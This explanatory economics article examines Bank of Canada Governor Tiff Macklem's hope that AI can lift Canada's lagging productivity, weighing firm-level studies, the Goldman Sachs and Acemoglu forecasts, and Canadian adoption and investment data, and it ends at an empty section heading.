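# Tiff Macklem on AI as a possible answer to Canada's weak productivity growth

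## Canada's productivity problem and why the central bank governor speaks about it

Tiff Macklem has been Governor of the Bank of Canada, the country's central bank, since 2020. The Bank's job is to keep inflation close to 2% a year, and its main tool is the interest rate. Since September 2024 Macklem has also spoken publicly about artificial intelligence, largely because Canada's output per hour of work has grown slowly for about twenty years and has fallen well below the American level. He hopes AI will help, but he has warned that the gains are uncertain and may take many years to arrive.

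Macklem joined the Bank as a researcher in 1984, the year he finished a master's degree at Western University. According to *Macklem is stepping aside after a career of consummate public service* (Carmichael, 2026), he contributed to the research that led Canada to become the second country to set interest rates by targeting inflation. He was later dean of the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management, where he oversaw the expansion of the Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-ups working on machine learning and other science-based technologies. In September 2016 he told the magazine *Canadian Business* that almost every company would have an AI strategy within ten years. In November 2026 the Bank of Canada (2026) announced that he would not seek a second term as governor when his first expires on 2 June 2027.

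### What labour productivity consists of

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Statistics Canada calculates it by dividing real gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the economy produces, adjusted for inflation) by hours worked. Working longer hours does not by itself raise productivity, because it increases hours as well as output.

In *Time to break the glass*, a speech in Halifax on 26 March 2024, the Bank's Senior Deputy Governor, Carolyn Rogers, used a snow-clearing business to explain where productivity comes from (Rogers, 2024). Workers clear more driveways with solid shovels than with flimsy ones, and more still with snow blowers or ploughs, so productivity rises with capital per hour worked. Workers with more skill and training also get more done. The rest comes from how well the business combines its people and equipment, which depends on things like management,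 scale and competitive pressure. Economists call this total factor productivity (TFP) or, as Rogers did, multifactor productivity.

The standard way to add the parts up is:

growth of output per hour = α × growth of capital per hour + (1 − α) × growth of workers' skills + growth of TFP

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. The formula follows from assuming that output equals A × K^α × (qH)^(1−α), where K is capital, H is hours, q is the average skill of an hour's work and A is TFP. Dividing both sides by H and taking growth rates gives the formula's three terms. To use invented numbers, if α is 0.4, capital per hour grows 1% a year, skills grow 0.5% and TFP grows 0.3%, then output per hour grows 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1%.

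Statisticians can't measure TFP directly. They calculate it as the output growth that hours, machines and years of schooling don't explain, so it also includes any errors in measuring output or those inputs. This is one reason central bankers find the supply side of the economy hard to assess. Rogers listed generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, among the things that can raise TFP. AI's largest effect, if it comes, would probably show up in TFP, but the servers and software a company buys count as capital, and teaching staff to use them counts as skill.

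### Potential output when the workforce stops growing

Potential output is the most an economy can produce without pushing inflation up. Because output is hours multiplied by output per hour, the growth rates of the two roughly add:

growth of potential output ≈ growth of labour + growth of labour productivity

For a long time Canada could rely on labour force growth. In a speech to the Empire Club in Toronto on 5 February 2026, Macklem said the labour force had grown by almost 1½% a year on average over the past 20 years. The Bank of Canada now expects it to "hardly grow at all" over the next few years, because immigration and fertility have fallen.

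If productivity grows 1% a year, potential output also grows 1% a year when the labour force is flat, compared with about 2½% when the labour force was growing. To return to 2½%, productivity would have to grow 2½% a year, faster than the 2.1% growth in the United States over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. This calculation is rough because the labour force counts people, not hours, but a flat labour force clearly slows the growth of potential output.

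Slower growth of this kind need not make the average Canadian poorer. If the workforce grows more slowly because the population does, there are also fewer additional people to share the output, and income per person can still rise as fast as productivity. But the country can no longer expand total output and the tax base simply by adding people. The central bank also has to judge growth against a lower benchmark. In February the Bank forecast GDP growth of about 1¼% a year over two years. Macklem called that soft, and it is by the standards of the past two decades. But if potential output were growing at only 1% a year, growth of 1¼% would slowly use up spare capacity.

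### The record

Macklem says productivity growth picked up in both Canada and the United States in the second half of the 1990s, as computers and the internet spread. A note to his February 2026 speech cites estimates that information technology added 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points a year to Canada's productivity growth in that decade. He told the House of Commons finance committee in November 2025 that the improvement in Canada "kind of petered out in the early 2000s", while in the United States "it just kept going". He added that he did not have the full data in front of him (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #12 for Finance in the 45th Parliament, 1st session*).

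According to the figures Rogers used, the Canadian economy produced 88% as much per hour as the American one in 1984, but only 71% by 2022. Among the G7 group of rich countries, only Italy lost more ground to the United States over that period. A decline of that size means that American productivity grew faster than Canadian productivity by an average of a little under 0.6 of a percentage point a year. Macklem's point to the committee was that a gap this small goes unnoticed in any single year but does damage when it is repeated for decades.

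Canada trails the United States by a similar margin in income per person. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance's *FINA Committee Meeting* (2024) records that at an earlier hearing, on 29 October 2024, the MP Marty Morantz put Canada's GDP per person at 71% of the American figure. GDP per person is output per hour multiplied by hours worked per person. If Morantz's ratio and Rogers's are both right, hours per person are about the same in the two countries and nearly the whole income gap is a productivity gap. The two numbers refer to different years and Morantz was repeating press reports, so the match is limited evidence, but it does support Macklem's remark, a year later, that the difference in average incomes "is productivity growth".

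Statistics Canada's *Labour productivity, hourly compensation and unit labour cost, first quarter 2026* (2026) has more recent data, but only for the business sector.

| Change from a year earlier (%) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 6.7 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | −0.3 |
| Hours worked | 11.6 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Output per hour | −4.6 | 0.1 | −1.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | −0.6 |
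| Hourly pay and benefits | −1.0 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Labour cost per unit of output | 3.9 | 4.6 | 6.4 | 2.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 |

The 2021 column mostly reflects the pandemic, as hours recovered faster than output, so the next four years are more informative. Based on compounded annual rates, business output and hours worked each rose by about 11% between 2021 and 2025, while output per hour rose by about half a percent in total. Almost all of the growth came from more work, a source the Bank now expects to dry up. In February 2024, Macklem had said that Canada had been "very successful" at growing by adding workers, through immigration and rising participation by women, but less successful at raising what each worker produced.

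Productivity improved somewhat in 2024 and 2025, then fell by 0.3% in the last quarter of 2025 and by 0.5% in the first quarter of 2026. The second fall came from goods producers, whose output per hour dropped 1.7%, mainly because of construction and agriculture; in services it rose 0.3%. Total output has done better since. Statistics Canada's *Gross domestic product, income and expenditure, third quarter 2026* (2026) put GDP growth at 0.5% for the quarter, and Xinhua's *Canada's GDP rises 0.5 pct in Q3* (2026) reported growth per person of 0.4%, after 1% in the second quarter. Neither figure accounts for hours worked, so they don't show whether productivity has started to recover.

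Canada looks less unusual beside Europe. When the MP Éric Lefebvre asked for examples of productive countries other than the United States, Macklem answered that Britain, France and the eurozone were all close to Canada and had many of the same problems, including weak investment, heavy regulation and few large technology companies. On this view, the United States needs explaining as much as Canada does. The comparison with Britain may be out of date, though. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles report in *Q3 2026* that British output per hour rose 2.5% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Part of that rise comes from a new official method, which counts fewer hours than the old survey did, and one good year of growth is little evidence about the level of productivity. Still, Canadian business productivity was falling year over year at the start of 2026.

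### Why this is a central bank's business

Rogers's speech is the Bank's best-known statement on the subject. She compared the situation to the signs that tell people to break the glass in an emergency, and said it was time to break it. Business-sector productivity was then about the same as it had been seven years earlier. She raised the issue as a central banker because of inflation. She said globalisation, which had helped hold prices down for decades, was fading, while ageing populations, climate change and trade conflict would tend to push prices up. Higher productivity, she argued, would "inoculate" the economy against inflation.

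Weak productivity growth makes inflation harder to control because it raises the labour cost of each unit a company produces. That cost rises by roughly the growth of hourly pay minus the growth of productivity. Over the year to the first quarter of 2026, hourly pay in Canadian businesses rose 2.6% and productivity fell 0.6%, so labour cost per unit rose 3.2%. Had productivity grown at the recent American rate of 2.1%, the same pay increases would have raised labour cost per unit by only about 0.5%. Labour is not a firm's only cost, and firms can absorb some increases by accepting lower profits, but a 2% inflation target becomes difficult to hold if unit labour costs keep rising at 3% or more for long. Over the long run, a 2% target can accommodate pay growth of about 2% plus the growth of productivity.

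Macklem had made the link a few weeks before Rogers did. In an interview with the business publication *The Logic*, published on 7 February 2024 as *‘A source of concern’* (Carmichael, 2024), he said that strong productivity growth was letting American wages rise without feeding inflation. The Bank had expected a similar pickup in Canada once supply chains recovered from the pandemic and new workers gained experience. It had not come, and this was the "source of concern" in the headline. He was puzzled that Canada had highly productive companies in almost every industry but did not have more of them.

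Macklem largely concedes that a central banker can do very little about weak productivity. He said in February 2026 that monetary policy cannot restore the efficiency lost to trade barriers and will not have much effect on the adoption of AI. The Bank can keep prices stable, which makes it easier for businesses to plan. Macklem is also careful about the line between his job and that of elected politicians. In October 2024 Morantz pressed him repeatedly to say whether a rise in capital gains tax would hurt productivity. Macklem would not say, although he did speak of a "serious productivity problem" and named broad obstacles such as barriers between provinces and slow regulatory approvals.

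But the Bank needs a view on productivity growth whether or not it can change productivity, because a wrong estimate leads it to set the wrong interest rate. Weak economic growth may come from a shortage of demand, which lower rates can help to fix, or from a loss of productive capacity. Cutting rates doesn't restore lost capacity, and it raises inflation later. The two causes look alike while they are happening, and Macklem told Carmichael that the Bank has far better data on demand than on supply.

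Macklem puts the argument more simply for the public. At the November 2025 hearing he said that economists worry most about productivity and Canadians worry most about the cost of living, and that these are "actually the same thing". Higher productivity allows higher wages, and people with higher incomes find life more affordable. This holds over decades, provided that wages keep up with productivity and the gains reach most workers. A central banker has a further reason to link the two, because a 2% inflation target slows the rise of prices but does not bring them back down after a burst of inflation, so affordability has to recover through incomes. Over shorter periods, pay and productivity can move in opposite directions. In 2023 hourly pay rose 4.9% while productivity fell 1.4%, which raised labour costs per unit of output.

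The slogan comes closest to being literally true in housing. Macklem told the same committee that productivity in homebuilding had been falling steadily and that houses were taking longer to finish. If builders need more hours for each house, the house costs more, whatever happens to interest rates. Macklem suggested modular construction as one remedy.

### When AI entered the argument

Macklem gave his first speech about AI as governor on 20 September 2024, at an economics conference in Toronto. Hemmadi (2024), in *Canada will have to wait for AI productivity boost*, described it as the first time Macklem had publicly discussed the technology's impacts. In the February 2024 interview, he had mentioned that he was speaking that evening with leading AI researchers in Montreal, and had named AI among the fields in which Canadian universities excel. He complained that the country has trouble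 turning such research into world-leading businesses, but did not say what AI might do for productivity.

In November 2025 Lefebvre, a member of Parliament, asked Macklem whether AI could help with the productivity problem. "I hope so," Macklem replied, and said that the American economy had so far benefited most from AI, which he found shocking given Canada's standing in AI research.

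## How AI could raise productivity, and the evidence Macklem cited

Macklem had given his reasons for that hope in the September 2024 speech, at a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American organisation of academic economists. He hedged heavily, and near the start of the text, the Bank of Canada's *Artificial intelligence, the economy and central banking*, he tells his audience to be "wary of anyone who claims to know where AI will take us".

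Macklem began from the view that AI has "all the hallmarks" of a general-purpose technology, one that, like electricity or the computer, spreads through the whole economy and leads to further inventions. He concluded from earlier ones that they take years to spread and that their first uses matter less than the new businesses and business models that come later. When an audience member asked about current use, he said most companies were "starting with lower-risk things", Hemmadi reported.

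According to *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, by economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, the productivity booms from the electric motor and the personal computer came more than a decade after the inventions. The gains began to show up in economy-wide data only when about half of the affected businesses had adopted the technology.

Economists identify general-purpose technologies after they have succeeded, so a list of them leaves out inventions that looked just as promising and then stalled. This is one weakness of arguing from history. Alexopoulos (2026), one of the Bank's external deputy governors, was more careful on this point than Macklem had been. In *AI is knocking*, she said that AI has many characteristics of a general-purpose technology "but not all of them, yet". It might still level off as a powerful tool for particular tasks or industries.

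Macklem had allowed for something similar when he asked whether AI would speed up productivity growth or be the latest in a chain of inventions, like the sewing machine, that keep productivity rising at its historical pace. Canada's historical pace has been too slow, so the second outcome would disappoint even if every office used AI.

### Three ways to get more from an hour of work

Macklem described three ways AI could raise productivity. AI can take over tasks that people do now. The workers it replaces can move to jobs in which they produce more. AI can also make new goods and services possible.

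Suppose an insurer needs 100 clerks to process its claims and AI cuts that to 80. Output per hour in the claims department rises by 25%, but the country's gain depends on what happens to the other 20 people. If they stay unemployed, Canada produces no more than before, although its output per hour worked still rises. If they find jobs that are more productive than their old ones, both total output and output per hour rise. If they move to less productive jobs, that offsets part of the insurer's gain in the national average.

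New products are harder to forecast. In his February 2026 speech, Macklem listed things the internet had made possible, including e-commerce, online booking and traffic warnings from satellite navigation. Nobody could have predicted their value by counting how many of the office tasks of 1990 a computer could do.

### Four early studies

Macklem called the early results from individual firms encouraging and cited four studies, all from 2023. None of them tests an AI system as capable as those that businesses can use now.

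*Artificial intelligence and firm-level productivity* (Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, 2023) analyzed a survey of 5,851 German firms, 409 of which used some form of AI in 2018, before today's generative tools arrived. It estimated that AI users sold 13.9% more than a firm with the same staff, equipment and purchased inputs would normally sell. The difference shrank to about 5.5% when the researchers also accounted for each firm's age, industry, research activity and software spending.

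It is hard to know how much of this AI caused. Firms using AI had 245 employees on average, compared with 84 for other firms, and were far more likely to do research continuously, so successful firms may have been quicker to try AI. Czarnitzki and his co-authors tried to isolate AI's effect with statistical instruments, which are factors that predict AI use but should not affect sales in any other way. Some of their estimates imply that AI more than triples a firm's sales, which is not believable, and they themselves called those estimates "somewhat high". When they compared the same firms' growth between 2017 and 2018, they found gains of between 1.2% and 6.2%. Macklem said only that German companies using AI were more productive. The study supports that, but it provides little evidence about the size of the effect.

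In the consultant study, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to instruct it. On tasks about developing and marketing a product, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality than those without it.

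The researchers also designed a business problem that GPT-4 would get wrong, in which consultants had to check a spreadsheet against interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% reached the correct answer, compared with 60% and 71% in the two groups with AI. Macklem mentioned that consultants worked better and faster with AI but left out this result. It matters for productivity because mistakes can offset the time saved, and staff can't always tell in advance which tasks AI will get wrong.

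In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,179 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let them compare agents who had the assistant with colleagues still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more issues per hour on average, and novices 34% more. In the final version, published in 2025, the average gain is 15%, and the most experienced agents became only slightly faster while the quality of their work fell a little. Macklem's explanation was that the AI shared best practices. That fits the pattern, since the best agents would have little to learn from a tool that passes on their own methods. But a gain of this kind stops growing once the weaker agents have caught up.

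Macklem said AI had halved the time needed for some programming tasks. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) hired 95 freelance programmers and asked them to write a simple web server in JavaScript. They gave a random 45 access to GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. Thirty-five people in each group finished, and they took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8%. The estimate is imprecise because the sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%. The researchers did not measure the quality of the code, and three of the four worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft.

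Later trials with a wider range of programmers have all found smaller gains, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming. The largest field experiment, at three organisations, found an effect about half as big, and less experienced programmers again benefited most. Companies' own measurements fall in the same range. Firms that had measured AI's effect on specific tasks, mainly customer support and software development, had a median gain of around 30%, according to a Goldman Sachs analysis reported by Fortune (2026) in March. Firms with good results are probably more likely to measure and publicise them. The Goldman Sachs analysis found no effect on the economy as a whole.

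Recent evidence from Canada is mostly self-reported. Alexopoulos cited a survey by the job site Indeed in which 57% of Canadians who use AI at work said it saved them one to two hours a day, and another 22% said three to five hours. One to two hours is 13% to 25% of an eight-hour day. If those answers were accurate and users spent the saved time producing more, their gains would be as large as those in the 2023 experiments. People are poor at estimating such savings, though, and some told Indeed that they used the time to improve their work-life balance. Alexopoulos also cited studies in which Canadian doctors saved three to four hours a week by having AI take notes and complete routine paperwork, which would be 6% to 8% of a 50-hour week.

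### Why gains at work do not add up to national growth

Macklem told the conference that studies of this kind "can't tell us how AI will affect the broader economy". The simplest reason is that each covers a small part of the economy. Peng and his co-authors noted that Americans in computer and mathematical occupations earned about 2% of US GDP in 2021. If AI halved the time needed for everything those people do, not just for building simple web servers, the direct saving would be about 1% of GDP.

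Most jobs are also a mixture of tasks, and AI speeds up only some of them. If writing code takes 30% of the time on a software project, halving the coding time shortens the project by 15%. Even if coding took no time, the project would still need 70% of its original hours for meetings, testing and approvals. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), which reviews the research on AI and growth, describes a model by the economists Jones and Tonetti in which the same limit applies across the whole economy. When tasks can't easily replace one another, the ones that improve slowly hold back growth, however good AI becomes at the rest.

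Another problem with studies that measure sales, such as the German one, is that a firm looks more productive when it uses AI to win customers from a competitor, even though the country gains much less than the firm does.

### The Goldman Sachs forecast and the $4,000

Macklem compared two forecasts of AI's effect on the whole economy. In the optimistic one, AI automates 25% of all work tasks in the United States and raises TFP by 9% over a decade, or 0.87% a year. Macklem said a similar rise in Canada would add roughly $4,000 a year to average income per person. That is the total increase in annual income once TFP has risen by the full 9%, not a new increase every year.

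Dividing $4,000 by 9% gives an average income of about $44,000. Macklem did not say which measure of income he used, but it can't have been GDP per person, which was above $70,000 in Canada in 2024, because 9% of that would be more than $6,000. After-tax household income per person, counting children, fits much better. If he used that measure, the $4,000 is a cautious estimate, though the forecast behind it is optimistic.

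The forecast comes from Joseph Briggs, a Goldman Sachs economist. *Gen AI* (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024) contrasts his view with those of two sceptics. Briggs estimated that generative AI would eventually raise American labour productivity by 15%. He multiplied this by labour's share of national income, 62%, to get the rise in TFP of about 9%. The other 6 percentage points come from investment, because businesses add equipment and buildings as their workers become more productive.

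These gains depend on businesses adopting AI widely, and Briggs did not expect that to happen quickly. He forecast that AI would raise American GDP by 6.1% by 2034, well short of 15%. If TFP fell short in the same proportion, it would be up by about 3.7% by then, and the equivalent for Canada would be about $1,600 a person instead of $4,000. Macklem's wording is understandable, because Nathan and Grimberg's summary gives both the 9% and the 6.1% as forecasts for the next decade, but the 9% is closer to an estimate of the gain after full adoption.

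Briggs also expected AI to replace some of the growth that other technologies would have brought, and to draw investment away from them. After allowing for this, he had raised his forecast of annual American growth by only 0.4 percentage points by 2034. His view partly matches Macklem's sewing-machine possibility.

Macklem cited the same report for his claim that workers changing jobs and new products provide most of the productivity gain, but the report's numbers offer limited support for it. Briggs's estimate was 8.7 points higher than the pessimistic one. He attributed about 4.6 points of the difference to AI automating more tasks, 1.7 to larger savings and higher output from workers who keep their jobs, and 2.4 to workers moving and new kinds of work. Even if all the extra output from workers who keep their jobs is counted as coming from new products, Macklem's two sources make up about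 a third of the 9.2% total. Briggs does argue that growth has historically come mainly from these sources, citing research that found 60% of American workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The pessimistic forecast is by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relied on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics that links savings on individual tasks to the productivity of the whole economy:

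growth of TFP ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

The 1% of GDP for programmers above is a calculation of this kind. For the whole economy, Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks. He assumed that only 23% of those would be worth automating within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. For the savings he averaged the call-centre study and an experiment on writing tasks, which gave 27% of labour costs. Since labour accounts for only about 57% of the cost of the tasks, the full calculation is:

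0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.7%

That is the total gain over ten years. The version of the paper that Macklem cited, whose abstract is in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), put the upper limit at 0.71%. Acemoglu later revised this to 0.66%, and to 0.53% after allowing for tasks that are harder for AI to learn. At 0.66%, the gain on the same $44,000 is about $290 a person.

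Acemoglu left out the programming experiment because he thought the task too simple to represent other work. Leaving it out makes little difference. Briggs calculated that including all the available studies would raise the average saving from 27% to 36%, and with 36% the formula still gives a ten-year gain of only 0.9%. The 23% figure matters far more, because without it the gain would be about 3%.

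This is also the assumption most open to challenge. It comes from a study of computer vision, in which AI interprets images. A factory that wants to inspect parts by camera may need a system built for the purpose, whereas an office can subscribe to a language model that millions of others already use. Briggs objected that new technologies tend to get cheaper quickly, so tasks that are too expensive to automate today will not stay that way. In a published discussion of the paper, Hémous (2025) stressed the uncertainty about both the spread of AI and its effect on innovation.

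Acemoglu did not deny that AI could transform science and create new products. He told Nathan and Grimberg that few such changes, if any, would come within ten years, and he doubted that more data and computing power would improve AI as quickly as the industry expected. Most of those ten years are still to come, but later evidence has gone against his doubts about the pace of improvement. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog, compares his inputs with estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, published in January 2026. In the early experiments, people worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast with AI. In Claude conversations from late 2025, the speed-up was 9 to 12 times. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the conversations have no control group and people bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well, but selection alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

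Anthropic used that data to estimate that AI could add 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth, or 0.7 to 1.2 points after adjustments. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. It uses Acemoglu's formula but replaces the 27% with a projected productivity gain of 175% and drops the 23%, which gives an estimated gain of about 20% over ten years.

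That last calculation puts 175% into the formula as a cost saving, which can never exceed 100%. Someone who produces 175% more per hour needs 64% less time for the same work. With 64% instead, the gain is about 7%. This is on the low side, because businesses would buy more of whatever had become cheaper. Using Acemoglu's 23% again would reduce the gain to less than 2%. Even with much better AI, the gain depends heavily on how many tasks businesses find worth handing over.

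Macklem also repeated the sceptics' point that AI could do harm by feeding internet addiction or helping malicious actors. Acemoglu had argued that some of the new tasks AI creates, such as designing algorithms for online manipulation, may have negative social value. These harms would not necessarily lower measured productivity, because businesses that sell addictive products still add to GDP. Output per hour could therefore rise more than people's welfare.

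### Compared with the computer

For scale, computers and the internet added an estimated 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points a year in Canada in the 1990s, which accumulates to between 4% and 6% over ten years. The last column of the table applies each ten-year gain to an income of $44,000.

| Estimate | Measure | Average per year (%) | Over ten years (%) | Equivalent per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, upper limit | TFP | 0.07 | 0.66 | $290 |
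| Information technology in Canada, 1990s | Labour productivity | 0.4–0.6 | 4.1–6.2 | $1,800–2,700 |
| Briggs, forecast for 2034 | GDP | 0.6 | 6.1 | $2,700 |
| Briggs, quoted by Macklem | TFP | 0.87 | 9 | $4,000 |
| Anthropic, after adjustments | Labour productivity | 0.7–1.2 | 7–13 | $3,200–5,600 |

The measures differ, and all the AI estimates are for the United States. Labour productivity and GDP include the effect of extra investment, which TFP leaves out, so the TFP rows look somewhat smaller than they would if measured the same way as the others. Acemoglu's forecast is still tiny by comparison, since even his estimate for GDP, which does include investment, is only 0.9% over the decade.

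Briggs's forecast for 2034 is roughly equal to the computer's effect in the 1990s. That seems a reasonable central guess, and the progress of AI since 2024 makes Acemoglu's figure look too low. For Canada, an extra 0.6 percentage points a year would roughly equal the average annual shortfall against American productivity growth since 1984. But Canada would stop falling further behind only if the United States did not get the same boost, and American companies have access to the same AI.

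## Slow adoption and weak investment in Canada

Macklem believes American companies have made more use of AI than Canadian ones. He finds this hard to accept because of Canada's part in the research. Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Rich Sutton in Edmonton have all won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and a speaker told a House of Commons committee that Canadian researchers "invented modern AI". That overstates Canada's role, since Americans and others did much of the work, but few countries of its size could make a similar claim.

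Macklem's remarks on the subject changed little in two years. Hemmadi reported that in September 2024 Macklem said most companies were not yet using AI for "transformative, revenue-generating things". On 29 October 2024 he told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Finance that Canadian businesses used AI less than the American average, that he hoped it would raise productivity, and that this would take time.

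When Macklem repeated this hope in November 2025, he used the example he knew best, the banks. He told the committee, in an exchange recorded on openparliament.ca, that they had invested a lot in AI and had started with customer service, complaints and regulatory compliance. They had not yet used it to increase revenue. So the pattern he had described a year earlier still held even in finance, one of the industries that use AI most. In May 2026 he told the committee that the United States was "far ahead of us".

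At the October 2024 hearing, Rogers said, "We won the Nobel Prize for AI, but we're not commercializing it", according to openparliament.ca. Hinton had shared the physics prize three weeks earlier. Macklem agreed later in the hearing and said that too many Canadian inventions become successful businesses in the United States.

Commercialising AI and adopting it are separate problems. If an American company buys a Toronto start-up, the profits and many of the best jobs may leave Canada, but an insurer in Winnipeg can still subscribe to the product. An insurer that never does so gets no productivity gain from the product, even if a Canadian invented it. Most of the countries that benefited from the computer played little part in developing it. Because AI companies are a small part of the economy, adoption by everyone else probably matters more for national productivity than commercialisation.

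### How many businesses use AI

In his February 2026 speech, Macklem cited a Statistics Canada finding that 12% of businesses used AI to produce goods or deliver services. He also cited the Bank of Canada's own survey of executives, the Business Leaders' Pulse, in which 8% reported significant use of AI in their operations and another 11% planned to use it within a year. Most reported infrequent use or none.

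He called the results broadly similar, but the questions differ. Statistics Canada counts any business that used AI for its goods or services in the previous twelve months, even if only rarely. A firm whose staff use AI only for internal emails may answer no. The Bank's 8% leaves out occasional users. The 11% of firms with plans to use AI did not necessarily plan significant use, so the two figures cannot be added to predict that 19% of firms will be heavy users by 2027.

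The 12% figure was also nine months old when Macklem quoted it. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) put the share of businesses using AI at 19.2% in the spring of 2026, up from 12.2% a year earlier and 6.1% in 2024. Use was highest in information and cultural industries, at 42.3%, followed by finance and insurance, at 40.4%. Only 9.2% of construction businesses and 4.5% of farming, forestry and fishing businesses used AI. Two in five businesses considered it irrelevant to what they do.

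More businesses have so far used AI than had planned to. In the third quarter of 2025, 14.5% told Statistics Canada that they planned to use it over the next year, but by the following spring 19.2% said they had used it. According to HCAMag's *Canadian employers remain optimistic about 12-month outlook*, the share with plans reached 25.2% in the third quarter of 2026. Friesen (2026) pointed out in *Half of Canadian businesses aren't buying the AI story* that another 52.7% had no such plans.

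Other surveys give quite different numbers. In a survey for Canada's Privacy Commissioner, 16% of businesses reported using AI in their operations in 2025, up from 6%, according to Western Standard. The Business Development Bank of Canada (BDC), a state-owned lender, found that 69% of small and medium-sized firms rarely or never use AI (McIntyre, 2026, *BDC launches programs to test Canadian AI tools in small businesses*).

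AI use appears far higher in surveys of individuals than in surveys of firms. More than two-thirds of business leaders told the Bank of Canada that they personally use AI tools in a typical work week. The Business Council of Alberta's *Canadians are increasingly using AI on the job* (2026) cites Statistics Canada figures showing that the share of workers using generative AI on the job rose from 17% in September 2024 to 30% in July 2025. Yet in 2026 only about 5% of all businesses, or about a quarter of those that reported using AI, named large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. Either much of the workers' use has little to do with what their firms sell, or managers don't know about it.

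| What the survey counted | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian businesses that used AI to produce goods or deliver services in the past 12 months | Spring 2026 | 19.2% |
| Canadian businesses planning to use AI in the next 12 months | Third quarter of 2026 | 25.2% |
| Canadian businesses with significant AI use in their operations | Cited in February 2026 | 8% |
| Canadian businesses using AI in their operations | 2025 | 16% |
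| Small and medium-sized Canadian businesses using AI more than rarely | 2026 | About 31% |
| Canadian workers using generative AI on the job | Mid-2025 | 30% |
| American businesses that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Late 2026 | About 25% |

The American figure comes from the U.S. Census Bureau's survey, which Fortune cited in December 2026. The Bureau asks about the past two weeks, which should produce a lower figure than Statistics Canada's question about a whole year, but it also counts functions such as accounting and marketing, which should produce a higher one. The American figure is also about seven months newer, and if Canadian use kept growing by 7 percentage points a year, it would have reached about 23% by then. These surveys are therefore weak evidence that many more American firms use AI, although they can't rule out a modest American lead.

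Macklem may still be right that American companies use AI more intensively. Digital Journal's *Canada is investing in AI but trailing the US on returns* (2026) reports a survey by the accounting and consulting firm RSM in which 41% of 203 Canadian business leaders planned to invest at least $1 million in AI that year, compared with 62% of American leaders. If the American companies were larger, a fixed dollar threshold would exaggerate the difference. Much of the American benefit Macklem spoke of in 2025 may also have come from building and selling AI, and Canadian companies cannot reproduce that benefit just by using AI.

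The federal government has set a target of 60% of businesses using AI by 2034, starting from "roughly 12% today", a figure that is already out of date. At the pace of the past year, Canada would pass 50% in the autumn of 2030 and reach 60% in early 2032. Goldman Sachs's economists found that earlier technologies began to show up in national data at roughly 50% adoption. The Canadian Science Policy Centre published an objection to the target, *We Should Not Care So Much About AI Adoption Rates* (2026). Such a target does have an obvious weakness, because a firm that uses AI once a year counts toward it.

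### Investment that barely grows

Macklem said in February 2026 that business investment had been weak across sectors, largely because of uncertainty about trade with the United States. He expected investment to strengthen as firms adapted and governments built more infrastructure.

At a hearing that May, the MP Pat Kelly read out figures from the Bank's latest forecast (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #37 for Finance in the 45th Parliament, 1st session*). Business investment had added 0.0 percentage points to GDP growth in 2025 and would add 0.1 in 2026. He asked Rogers whether anyone had broken the glass. She replied that investment was hard to measure amid so much uncertainty, that there had been some progress, and that she expected more as the economy restructured. When Kelly asked whether investment in intellectual property was any stronger, she did not have the breakdown.

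A contribution of zero does not mean that businesses stopped investing. It means they invested about as much as the year before:

contribution to GDP growth ≈ investment's share of GDP × growth of investment

If business investment is about a tenth of GDP, a contribution of 0.1 points to GDP growth implies that investment grows by only about 1%. Productivity depends on the total stock of equipment, which can rise even when investment is flat. A firm that starts with 100 machines, scraps 10 a year and buys 12 a year has 102 after a year, even though its investment doesn't grow. Slower population growth helps a little, because fewer new machines have to go to additional workers. Still, flat investment makes it hard for Canada to catch up with the United States, where investment is booming. Alexopoulos put AI-related investment by the largest American technology firms at about US$200 billion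 in 2024 and US$400 billion in 2025.

The outlook improved during 2026 and then worsened again. In the Bank of Canada's *Business Outlook Survey* (2026), published in October, firms' investment intentions for the third quarter were robust, but most had answered before trade talks with the United States broke down. Firms that answered afterwards were gloomier about exports and investment.

AI itself may slightly increase investment. *Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications*, by two of the Bank's economists (Chawla and Arnburg, 2026), analyzes a survey in which firms expected, on balance, that AI would increase their capital spending over the next year, and by slightly more over three years. The firms expected little effect on employment in the first year and modest net job losses over three years.

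### "Own goals"

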